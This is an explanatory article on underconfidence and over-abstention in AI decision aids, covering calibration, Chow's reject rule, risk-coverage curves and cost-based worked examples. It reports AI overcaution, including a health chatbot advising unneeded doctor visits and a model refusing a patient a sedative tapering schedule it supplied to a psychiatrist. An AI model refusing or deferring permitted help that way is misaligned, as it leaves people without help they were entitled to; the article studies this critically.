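# Underconfidence and excessive abstention in AI decision support

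## What it means for a decision aid to commit too little

A decision-support system is a computer program that advises someone making a decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a driver choosing a route. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how such systems in medicine have typically returned one fixed output, such as a risk score or a guideline recommendation. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, accept almost any question in ordinary words, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians now use them.

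A decision aid can fail by being confidently wrong or by committing too little. It can commit too little by giving no answer, adding too many qualifications to a good answer, stating less confidence than its record warrants, or offering a range too wide to act on.

Confident error is better known than excessive abstention, with good reason. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." The same is often true of language models. *AbstentionBench* (2025) and *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) both report models that answer questions with no correct answer. People complain less about systems that commit too little, but that is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

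### A clinic and its tool

Suppose a nurse at a small rural clinic uses a tool that assesses photographs of moles to help decide whether to send a patient with a dark mole home or to hospital for a biopsy. The nurse is the *operator*, the person who uses the system's output to make a decision. The tool might return "benign" or "probably benign, though image quality can affect this result". It might instead estimate the chance of melanoma at somewhere between 2% and 40%, or give no assessment and forward the photograph to a dermatologist with a nine-week backlog.

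*Abstention* means that the system gives no answer on a case it was given. *Deferral* is abstention that passes the case to a person or another system, here the dermatologist. The *fallback* is whatever then decides the case, and it need not be an expert. If the tool returns a blank screen, the fallback is the nurse alone, and if the nurse sends the patient home with a leaflet, it may be nobody. The fallback matters because, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes, once a declined case moves to another decision maker, we should judge the output of the whole arrangement.

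*Hedging* is answering with qualifications that weaken the answer. Researchers disagree about when it counts as abstention. The grading instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count a guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty, and classifies a reply that both declines and guesses as a partial abstention. Counting guesses as answers suits decision support better, because "probably benign" gives a nurse something to act on, unlike a blank screen.

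A decision aid can answer with a range that is too wide to use. If it puts the chance of melanoma between 2% and 40%, the two ends call for different actions. The width of a range is also a poor guide to the quality of the estimate inside it. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) point out that a wide interval does not necessarily mean a large error. A nurse may therefore get an unusable range from a tool whose best single estimate was good.

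Over a year, the nurse uploads 1,000 photographs and the tool answers on 700 of them. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, is 70%. If 35 of the 700 answers are wrong, its *selective risk*, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 5%. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the tool can distinguish hard cases from easy ones, also lowers selective risk. Neither figure measures what happened to the other 300 patients.

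*Confidence* is the probability the tool attaches to its own answer. *Calibration* is agreement between that probability and the share of answers that prove right. To check it, the clinic would collect every answer the tool gave at 80% confidence and see what share the biopsies and follow-up visits confirmed. If the share is 80%, the tool is calibrated at that level. If it is 60%, the tool is overconfident. If it is 95%, the tool shows *underconfidence*, because it is right more often than its stated confidence implies. In yes-or-no forecasts, underconfidence means that the probabilities are too close to 50%. Among moles to which the tool assigns a 30% chance of melanoma, perhaps only 10% are melanomas, and among those at 70%, perhaps 90% are. *Recalibration* uses a formula fitted to past outcomes to adjust the probabilities, which can bring them closer to the observed rates. Calibration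 can be judged only over many answers, because one biopsy cannot show that "80%" was the wrong number.

The nurse can also respond wrongly to the tool's output. In *disuse*, an operator rejects advice that was correct or would have helped. In an *override*, an operator dismisses a warning without following it, whether or not it should have been followed.

### When holding back is right

A decision aid should abstain when the evidence does not settle the case, and engineers have studied how to build tools that do this since 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists three hoped-for benefits: better accuracy on the cases the model decides, more trust from users, and less work for experts, who see only a small number of cases. It also distinguishes two situations in which a model should abstain.

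One situation is ambiguity. A harmless mole and an early melanoma may look identical in a photograph. If they do, more photographs will not teach the tool to tell them apart, though a biopsy might distinguish them. (Hendrickx and colleagues also count it as ambiguity when the type of model is too simple to capture the real pattern.) The other situation is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data because the lesion is rare or the camera is broken.

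How an operator should respond to a system's uncertainty depends on its source. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* distinguishes uncertainty that no further data would remove, which calls for managing the risk, from gaps in the model's knowledge, which call for more data, an expert's opinion, or no automated decision at all. Most clinical AI systems merge the two into one confidence score, so a doctor may mistake gaps in the model's knowledge for real medical complexity. *CURE-AI* outlines a better output. When twelve hours of readings from a patient's glucose sensor are missing, the proposed system pauses its treatment recommendation and asks the clinician to load them. This abstention is useful because the clinician learns what data the system needs to resume.

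A nurse cannot tell justified uncertainty from underconfidence by looking at the screen, because both might appear as "60%". The only way to distinguish them is to check how often the tool's past answers at 60% were right. About six times in ten means the uncertainty was justified, while nine times in ten means the tool was underconfident.

*Over-abstention* means abstaining on a case where the system's answer would have led to a better result than the fallback. Suppose the tool would be right on 80% of the photographs on which it abstains. If a dermatologist can examine the patient tomorrow and is right 95% of the time, the tool should abstain. If the patient must wait nine weeks, or if the nurse decides alone and is right 65% of the time, abstaining probably does harm. So the same tool, with the same accuracy and threshold, can abstain correctly in a city hospital and over-abstain in a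 village.

Underconfidence and over-abstention can occur separately. A perfectly calibrated tool over-abstains if its owner forbids it to answer below 95% confidence and the fallback is poor. An underconfident tool with no such rule answers every case but reports confidence that is too low. In practice, underconfidence often causes over-abstention, because many systems abstain whenever confidence drops below a set level, and an underconfident system drops below it too often.

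Researchers have begun to measure wrong abstention and wrong commitment side by side. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice science questions, both with an option to abstain. One version contains the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. Abstaining when the correct answer is present is a "false abstention", and choosing any other option when it is missing is a "false commitment". Using both versions stops a model from scoring well by always answering or always abstaining. But the test does not account for what happens after a model abstains. A false abstention counts against a model even if it would otherwise have picked a wrong option, although in a clinic abstaining might have spared a patient a bad decision.

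### Both failures in one system

The same AI systems can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the evidence does not support sorting them into reckless and timid types. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time. One set varied difficulty while holding everything else fixed. Each model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated its confidence that the guess would fall within a given number of years of the truth. American life tables supplied the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence where the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated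 80.5% where the true probability was 92.0%.

The same models were overconfident on the hard version of a task and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when difficulty changes. The effect makes averages misleading. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but cutting every confidence figure by nine points would make them even more underconfident on the easy version.

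*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in medical advice about urgency. The study tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints, it advised seeing a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home. These unneeded referrals are a kind of over-caution, and they burden both the patient and the clinic.

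The emergency figure is fragile because it rests on only four written cases of two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four cases, without the variants, on six other models. The models recommended less than emergency care in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter in the original exam format, and in 50% when they replied in free text. Every free-text failure recommended same-day care, but the scoring scale had no option between emergency care and "within 24–48 hours". Many free-text replies also made their advice conditional on something the patient should check first. A hedged answer can therefore count as a dangerous error or as reasonable advice, depending on how the scorer reads it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did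 not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their result limits how far the original rate generalises but does not overturn it.

### Abstention and refusal

A language model may also decline a question that it could answer, because answering would be unsafe. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this safety refusal in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. Epistemic abstention instead comes from uncertainty, insufficient evidence or a false premise in the question. If the nurse uploads a blurred photograph and the tool returns nothing, the tool is abstaining, and a sharper photograph may get an answer. When a chatbot declines to tell someone the fatal dose of a painkiller, further evidence is not supposed to change the outcome.

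The literature often uses "abstention" for more than one kind of declining. Wen and colleagues, for instance, include cases where a model declines because of the question, the limits of its knowledge, or human values such as safety and privacy. Abstention rates from different studies may therefore measure quite different things. From here on, abstention means only declining for lack of knowledge or evidence.

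The wording of a reply does not always show whether it is a refusal or a deferral, because "please consult a professional" can serve as either. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a test of what medical answers leave out, includes a case in which a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, the psychiatrist has retired, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 declined in all five graded replies when the patient asked for a tapering schedule, but supplied one all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. The two questions also differed in wording, but the model plainly had the information, so its reply to the patient was a refusal, even though it sent the patient to other doctors as a deferral would.

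### Why abstention looks safe

If the tool returns "benign" and the mole is a melanoma, the error can be traced to the tool. The photograph, the answer and the biopsy are in one file, and the clinic can complain to the manufacturer. If the tool defers and the melanoma spreads during the nine weeks, the file shows a long waiting list. If the tool returns nothing and the nurse guesses wrong, the file shows a nurse's mistake. The tool's own log contains no error in either of the last two cases. If a score counts only wrong answers, abstaining more can never make it worse, and a tool can get a perfect score by never answering.

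When a decision aid abstains, someone still has to make the decision. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies this to a system for cars that receive reports of hazards ahead. A car may withhold judgement while the reports offer little evidence, but it is still moving and must eventually either keep to its route or leave it. The study therefore treats abstention as a waiting state and counts any doubt that remains at the end as a missed hazard or a needless detour. Few clinics have such a clear way to account for abstention.

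When a system abstains, evaluators usually have no answer to grade. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats the score a withheld answer would have earned as missing data that evaluators have to estimate.

Medicine had this trouble with omissions long before it had AI. In nursing, errors of commission may lead to malpractice claims, while staff often rationalise missed care and leave it unresolved, according to *A cross‐sectional observational study of missed nursing care in hospitals in China*. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* compared staff incident reports with reviewers' findings from patients' charts. Diagnosis or assessment problems made up 0.8% of the incident reports and 16% of the chart findings. The charts were of patients who had died, so the groups differ, but a gap of that size suggests that staff seldom report some kinds of failure.

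Tests of AI can also overlook the harm of withheld help. In IatroBench, Gringras scored replies separately for harmful content and for leaving out needed help. A detailed evaluation using a physician's checklist found harmful omissions in 551 replies, but a quicker AI judge gave 477 of those (86.6%) a score of zero for omission. Two physicians who used the quick judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rules, under which a refusal that points the user to help scores as nearly harmless. The detailed evaluator was also a language model. The scenarios were built to set safety against helpfulness, so most of the withholding was closer to refusal than to abstention. The result shows that scoring rules meant to measure omissions can miss harmful ones, but it does not estimate how often abstention hurts people.

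Wu and colleagues used 100 real consultations between general physicians and specialists to estimate the harm of inaction. Doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but these were recommendations missing from answers the systems did give, rather than abstentions. The 37% figure doesn't measure the harm of abstention either, because an abstaining tool normally leaves a physician in charge, which is much better than doing nothing. It does show that abstention shouldn't be assumed harmless.

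Research on abstention has mostly assumed that it is beneficial. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the field as moving toward "optimizing the mechanisms of abstention rather than questioning its value". To test whether abstention helped its patients, the clinic would have to store the answers its tool withheld on those 300 photographs, follow each patient to a diagnosis, and compare the answers with the diagnoses, taking into account how many weeks each patient waited.

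## What an abstention costs

When a decision aid abstains, the fallback may make mistakes, a reviewer has to spend time on the case, and waiting may cause harm. Coverage and selective risk don't include these effects. They measure only the share of cases the system answers and how well it does on them at each level of caution.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

Number the cases from 1 to n. For case i, let gᵢ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let eᵢ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

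coverage = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

selective risk = (g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a more general form in which eᵢ can be any measure of loss, so a large mistake can count for more than a small one.

The risk-coverage curve shows the result of every possible confidence threshold at once. To draw it:

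1. Collect cases with known right answers that the system did not see in training.
2. Make the system answer all of them, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
3. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
4. Start with the most confident case and add the others one at a time, computing coverage and selective risk after each addition.
5. Plot selective risk against coverage.

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate of a system that always answers. If confidence carries information about accuracy, the curve falls towards the left, where the system answers only the cases it is most confident about. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve is roughly flat. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so halving every confidence figure would leave it unchanged, and a badly underconfident system can have an excellent curve.

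Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. One classifier used its highest output score as its confidence. Its selective risk, the error rate on the pictures it answered, was 6.79% at full coverage, 2.89% at 90% and 0.42% at 70%. Per 1,000 pictures, the first 50 abstentions removed about 25 errors. The last 50, which took coverage from 75% to 70%, removed only about 2, so about 48 of those withheld answers were right.

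### Chow's rule

Whether it is worth losing 48 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones depends on what errors and abstentions cost. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, worked out the best policy in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of an abstention. Answering then costs E × (1 − p) on average. Chow's rule is to abstain only when that exceeds A, or in other words when

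p < 1 − A/E

If the cases do not affect one another, choosing the lower-cost action on each gives the lowest total cost. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate this rule for a choice between two options and note that the threshold for abstaining depends on the relative costs of an error and an abstention. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that, with two options, abstaining must cost less than half as much as an error, because otherwise a coin toss would cost no more on average.

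In the simplest version A is a fixed number. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which it can differ from case to case, which suits decision support better because the fallback makes mistakes too, and more of them on some cases than on others. If the fallback is right with probability h, and using it costs r, then A = E × (1 − h) + r. Putting this into Chow's rule gives a simple result: the system should answer when

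p > h − r/E

The threshold is the fallback's accuracy minus the price of using it, with that price measured in errors.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a tool faces 1,000 cases. It is right 95% of the time on 600 of them, 80% on 300 and 55% on 100, and its stated confidence matches these figures. When it abstains, a human reviewer decides, and the reviewer is right 75% of the time in each group. An error counts as a loss of 1, whoever makes it, and a review adds a loss of 0.05. The expected loss from abstaining is therefore 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 per case, so the tool should answer whenever it is over 70% likely to be right. It should answer the 900 cases in the first two groups and defer the other 100.

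| Policy | Tool's errors | Reviewer's errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 135 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Defer the last 100 | 90 | 25 | 5 | 120 | 10% |
| Defer the last 400 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 150 | 5% |

The policy with the highest cost has the lowest selective risk. It looks accurate because the tool's record omits the reviewer's 100 errors. A manager who compared only selective risk would choose it, even though it is worse than never abstaining.

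Researchers have criticised selective risk on other grounds, but their remedies do not necessarily help here. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes counting undetected errors as a share of all cases, including those the system withholds, which allows a fairer comparison of confidence scores across the whole curve. On the thousand cases, however, this measure falls from 13.5% to 9% to 3% as the tool defers more, so it also favours the costliest policy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that an abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, so any single score over all questions has to give it some value relative to correct and incorrect answers. A developer who rewards a model for abstaining during training also has to choose this value.

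The example also shows when to stop abstaining. The first 100 deferrals each prevent 0.45 of a tool error on average, the next 300 prevent 0.20 each, and the remaining 600 prevent 0.05 each. Since a deferral counts as 0.30 of an error, only the first 100 are worth making. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) takes the general rule from Chow's work. On a plot of the tool's errors against its abstentions, the slope at any point equals the rejection threshold, stated as a probability of error, so abstaining prevents the most errors at first and progressively fewer after that.

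Hellman and Raviv prove a limit that can serve as a rough check for over-abstention. If a calibrated tool properly defers a case at a 70% threshold, its chance of error on that case is at least 30%. A tool that would be wrong on 13.5% of all cases can therefore properly defer at most 13.5/30, or 45%, of them. If a clinic's tool has this error rate but abstains on 60% of cases, the clinic can conclude that the real threshold is above 70% or that the tool's stated confidence is too low.

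### Three ways to set the threshold

Chow's rule requires someone to specify the cost of an abstention, which many people are reluctant to do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting the costs for an autopilot that disengages itself. Engineers therefore often set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which studies systems that rank pairs of items, prefers a coverage target because the correct cost of abstaining is hard to specify.

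*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that a fixed cost for abstaining, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to give the most likely answer but abstain when the expected error is above a threshold. The three differ in how the threshold is set.

A target therefore implies a cost for each abstention, even if nobody has stated it. To get selective risk down to 5% in the example, the tool must defer cases it would get right 80% of the time. Deferring them makes sense only if an abstention costs less than 0.20, but it costs 0.30. A coverage target of 90% happens to produce the best policy for the current mix of cases, but it wouldn't if the mix changed. If 200 of next month's 1,000 cases were hard, the tool would have to answer 100 of them at 55% accuracy, whereas under Chow's rule it would defer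 all 200.

Coverage targets are also easy to miss. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold so that a standard network would answer 75% of its training pictures, but it answered only 64% of new ones. Networks tend to be more confident about pictures they have trained on, so a threshold set on those pictures is too strict for others. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by setting the threshold on a fresh sample, which needs no labels because coverage does not depend on which answers are right.

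The best confidence threshold can depend on how much weight an abstention is given relative to an error. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines computer access control systems that grant a request, deny it or escalate it to someone else. At a 95% confidence threshold, one system wrongly denied only 0.005% of legitimate requests but escalated 75.7% of them. The study then varied the weight of an escalation relative to a wrongful denial, while capping wrongful grants at 2%. The 95% threshold was best when that weight was below 0.0023. As the weight rose, the best threshold fell to 90%, 80%, 70% and then 60%, and above about 0.21 a different design was best. The right weight could not be determined from the accuracy data, and there was no data on how long escalations took, so the study reported denials and escalations separately instead of combining them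 into one figure.

A better target is the accuracy of the whole arrangement. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate it as

coverage × accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × the reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases

They then look for the cheapest policy that meets a required level of overall accuracy. In the thousand-case example, overall accuracy is 86.5% if the tool answers everything, 88.5% if it defers 100 cases and 87% if it defers 400. No threshold reaches 90%, although the tool can be 95% accurate on the cases it answers. The clinic needs a better tool or a better reviewer to reach 90%.

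Chatrath and colleagues applied this method to 16 AI systems that audited patient records, using 750 cases. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). For AI and reviewers together to reach 76% accuracy, humans had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A system needs less review if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly. The review percentages depend on an assumption about how often reviewers succeed, so they are better evidence about the difference between the systems than about how much review a real hospital would need.

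### When the fallback changes

The reviewer in the example was mediocre but prompt. The table below uses the same tool and 1,000 cases, and changes only what happens after an abstention. Suppose that a ten-week wait does, on average, 0.40 times as much harm as an error, and that doing nothing is right in 40% of the cases nobody takes up.

| Fallback | Cost per abstention | Answer when confidence is above | Answer everything | Defer the last 100 | Defer the last 400 |
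|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, 75% right | 0.30 | 70% | 135 | 120 | 150 |
| Expert, 97% right, available now | 0.08 | 92% | 135 | 98 | 62 |
| The same expert after ten weeks | 0.48 | 52% | 135 | 138 | 222 |
| Nobody | 0.60 | 40% | 135 | 150 | 270 |

If a good expert is available immediately, the tool should defer 400 cases, which cuts the total cost by more than half. The tool should answer every case if the same expert is not available for ten weeks, including the 100 cases on which it is barely more accurate than a coin flip. If a manufacturer ships the same threshold to every customer, the threshold will be wrong for some of them.

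A single figure for the reviewer's accuracy can also be misleading. As Chatrath and colleagues note, deferred cases are not a random sample and may be harder for people too. Suppose the reviewer is right on 75% of cases overall but only 60% of the 100 cases that the tool finds hard. Deferring those 100 leads to 40 errors, and the reviews count as 5 more. Answering them also totals 45, so deferring them has no benefit. Deferring the middle 300 cases would help only if the reviewer were right on more than 85% of them. A clinic can compare these break-even figures with its reviewers' record. Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting a similar figure, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy still meets its target.

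Abstaining can also deprive the fallback of information. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A tool limited to yes-or-no answers can say "no cancer", which is probably right, or abstain because the case is unclear. Either way, the radiologist does not see the 30% estimate, which might change the patient's care. Fisch and colleagues propose that a tool should abstain when its probability is unreliable and otherwise report the probability, even if it is near 50%. In the formula, withholding a useful probability lowers h, the accuracy of whoever decides next.

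### The argument for caution

The example leaves out irreversible errors, inputs unlike the training data, and poorly measured error rates. Each can justify a threshold above 70%.

In Chow's rule, an irreversible error, such as removing a healthy organ, has a larger E. If abstaining still costs 0.30 but an error by the tool costs 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 70% to 97%, and the tool should defer all 1,000 cases. Deferring them all is right if the reviewer's mistakes are milder than the tool's, perhaps because the tool's answer triggers surgery while the reviewer begins with another test. The deferrals still cost 300 in total, from 250 reviewer errors and the 1,000 reviews themselves.

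Often, though, the fallback makes the same kind of mistake. A patient who loses a healthy organ is harmed just as much when a person made the decision. E then applies to the reviewer's errors as well as the tool's, and raising it to 10 lifts the threshold h − r/E only from 70% to 74.5%. A larger E makes the cost of a review negligible but does not make the reviewer more accurate, so the threshold can never exceed the reviewer's own accuracy of 75%. With E at 10, the three policies cost 1,350, 1,155 and 1,320, and deferring the last 100 cases still has the lowest cost.

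Waiting can do irreversible harm too. With the original reviewer, if one deferred patient in twenty gets worse in the queue, and the harm is ten times that of an ordinary error, each abstention carries an additional expected harm of 0.50. The threshold then falls from 70% to 20%.

When only one of two answers is dangerous, the tool can choose the other. Suppose a missed melanoma does 10 units of harm and a needless biopsy does 1. For a mole with a 20% chance of melanoma, "benign" has an expected harm of 2 and "biopsy" an expected harm of 0.8. The danger of missing a cancer is therefore a reason to recommend the biopsy, and it justifies abstaining only if the fallback has an expected harm below 0.8.

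Some people will feel that certain harms should be capped rather than traded off against other outcomes. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional constraint, such as a maximum probability of a specified severe event. The constraint covers the whole arrangement, so a severe event counts equally against a policy whether it follows human review or an automatic answer.

Unfamiliar inputs need an extra term. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. It should abstain when

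expected error + (U − V) × π/(1 − π) × L > A

The expected error here is calculated as if the case were familiar. U is the cost of answering an unfamiliar case, V is the cost of abstaining on an unfamiliar case, and A is the cost of abstaining on a familiar one. π is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, and L is how many times more likely this input is among unfamiliar cases than among familiar ones. When π is zero, the extra term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

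Suppose the tool's expected error on a photograph is 5%, 1% of all photographs are unfamiliar, U is 1, and V and A are both 0.30. If the photograph is ten times likelier to come from the unfamiliar group (L = 10), the extra term is about 0.07. The total is then 0.12, well below 0.30, so the tool should answer. It should abstain only once L passes about 35. An odd-looking input therefore justifies some added caution, in proportion to how odd it is and how often such inputs occur. The extra term also depends on the fallback. If the lesion is so rare that the reviewer can't recognise it either, V approaches U and the term shrinks towards zero.

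A model's ordinary confidence cannot replace a separate check for novelty. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives one example where Chow's rule, which rejects cases with low confidence, rejects every case the best rule would accept, and another where it accepts every case the best rule would reject. A system that relies on confidence alone may therefore abstain too often or too rarely.

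Unknown error rates justify caution when someone needs a guarantee, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give a method for providing one. It tries a series of thresholds on a sample of cases with known answers and counts the errors among those the system would answer. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, above which so few errors would be very unlikely, and it looks for the threshold that keeps this limit just below the target. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 2% and 99.9% certainty, the resulting system answered 84.7% of new pictures and got 1.49% of them wrong. The gap between 1.49% and 2% is a safety margin, which the system gained by answering fewer pictures. Guarantees can also force abstention. *BARS* (2026) cites a proof that any method that assumes nothing about the data and must respect a coverage constraint has to abstain on a fixed fraction of inputs when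 the system's underlying error rate is above a set level.

In the thousand-case example, suppose the clinic has checked only 20 of the 300 middling cases and found 16 right. The best estimate of the tool's accuracy is 80%, but the clinic can be 95% sure only that it is above about 60%. A cautious manager would defer all 300. If the clinic had checked 200 cases and found 160 right, the lower limit would be about 75%, and the tool could answer. Checking more cases protects against overestimating the tool's accuracy, as deferral was meant to, but doesn't require the tool to keep deferring.

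The same doubt applies to the reviewer. If the clinic's figure of 75% also comes from 20 cases, the lower limit for the reviewer is about 54%, which is worse than the tool's. Being cautious about the tool while treating the reviewer's accuracy as certain biases the comparison towards abstaining. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by using a lower limit for the reviewer too when that figure is an estimate. Someone who only wants the lowest average cost does not need a margin for either, because if the tool's error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected cost of answering is the same as if it were known to be 20%.

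*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when a tool's stated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Raising the threshold partly compensates for overconfidence but makes the effects of underconfidence worse. Suppose the tool states 65% confidence on the 300 cases where it is actually right 80% of the time. With the correct threshold of 70%, it will defer all of them, and the total cost will rise from 120 to 150, more than if it had never abstained.

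## Probabilities that are too cautious, and how to correct them

Chow's rule gives good decisions only if a tool's stated confidence is close to the actual probability that it is right. If a tool is consistently underconfident, its owner can often correct its confidence figures with a one-line formula, without retraining it. But the same formula makes a well-calibrated tool's figures worse, so the owner first has to check whether the tool is underconfident.

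### The calibration plot

A calibration plot compares stated probabilities with what happened. To draw one for yes-or-no forecasts:

1. Collect past forecasts with known outcomes.
2. Group them by stated probability, for instance everything from 65% to 75%.
3. Work out the share of events in each group that happened.
4. Plot that share on the vertical axis against the group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis.

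A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probability they were given. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster's points form an S-shaped curve that runs below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. For example, events given a 30% chance might happen 19% of the time, and events given a 70% chance might happen 81% of the time. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, running above it on the left and below it on the right. If the diagram instead plots a tool's accuracy against its confidence in its own answers, underconfidence appears as points above the diagonal.

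Sometimes forecasts are too low or too high everywhere, so the whole curve lies to one side. This lean towards "no" or "yes" is easy to confuse with underconfidence. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had several language models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were completed, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%. Because most of the trials were completed, either a lean towards "no" or a pull towards 50% would produce averages like these, and only the plot can show which explanation is right.

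A calibration plot needs a lot of data. If a calibrated tool makes 50 forecasts at 70%, the share that come true will usually fall between 57% and 83%, so an observed 81% is only weak evidence of underconfidence. With 500 forecasts, the range narrows to between 66% and 74%.

### The Brier score

The usual single measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

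Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster cannot change it by stating a different probability. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability and is zero only when p equals q. Shading a forecast towards 50% to look modest therefore adds the same penalty as exaggerating it by the same amount.

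### Stretching the probabilities

The standard correction for underconfidence is

p′ = σ(a · logit p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the corrected one. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The parameter a scales the logit, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. When a is greater than 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremising*. When a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%, which helps an overconfident tool.

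The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power a. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33. With a = √3, or about 1.73, those odds become 4.34, which is a probability of 81%. A forecast of 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays at 50%.

This version always leaves 50% unchanged, so it cannot correct a bias towards "yes" or "no". A fuller version, Platt scaling, adds a second number b, giving σ(a · logit p + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, 50% becomes 57% and 70% becomes 76%. Analysts usually fit a and b to past outcomes.

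Both versions keep the forecasts in the same order as long as a is positive, so the tool gets no better at separating hard cases from easy ones and its risk-coverage curve does not change. The correction only changes which cases clear a fixed threshold.

In the thousand-case example, understated confidence on the 300 middling cases made the tool defer them, which raised the total cost from 120 to 150. Even a reported confidence of 69%, one point below the threshold, is enough to cause these deferrals. The correction with a = √3 turns 69% into 80%, so the tool answers those cases again and the cost returns to 120. Lowering the threshold to 62% on the tool's uncorrected scale would fix the deferrals just as well, but the operator would still see 69% beside answers that are right 80% of the time.

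Overconfidence would also raise the total cost. If the tool reported 72% on the 100 cases where it is right only 55% of the time, it would answer them, and the total cost would be 135. In this example, underconfidence adds 30 to the total cost and overconfidence adds 15, but the comparison depends on how many cases are near the threshold and how good the reviewer is.

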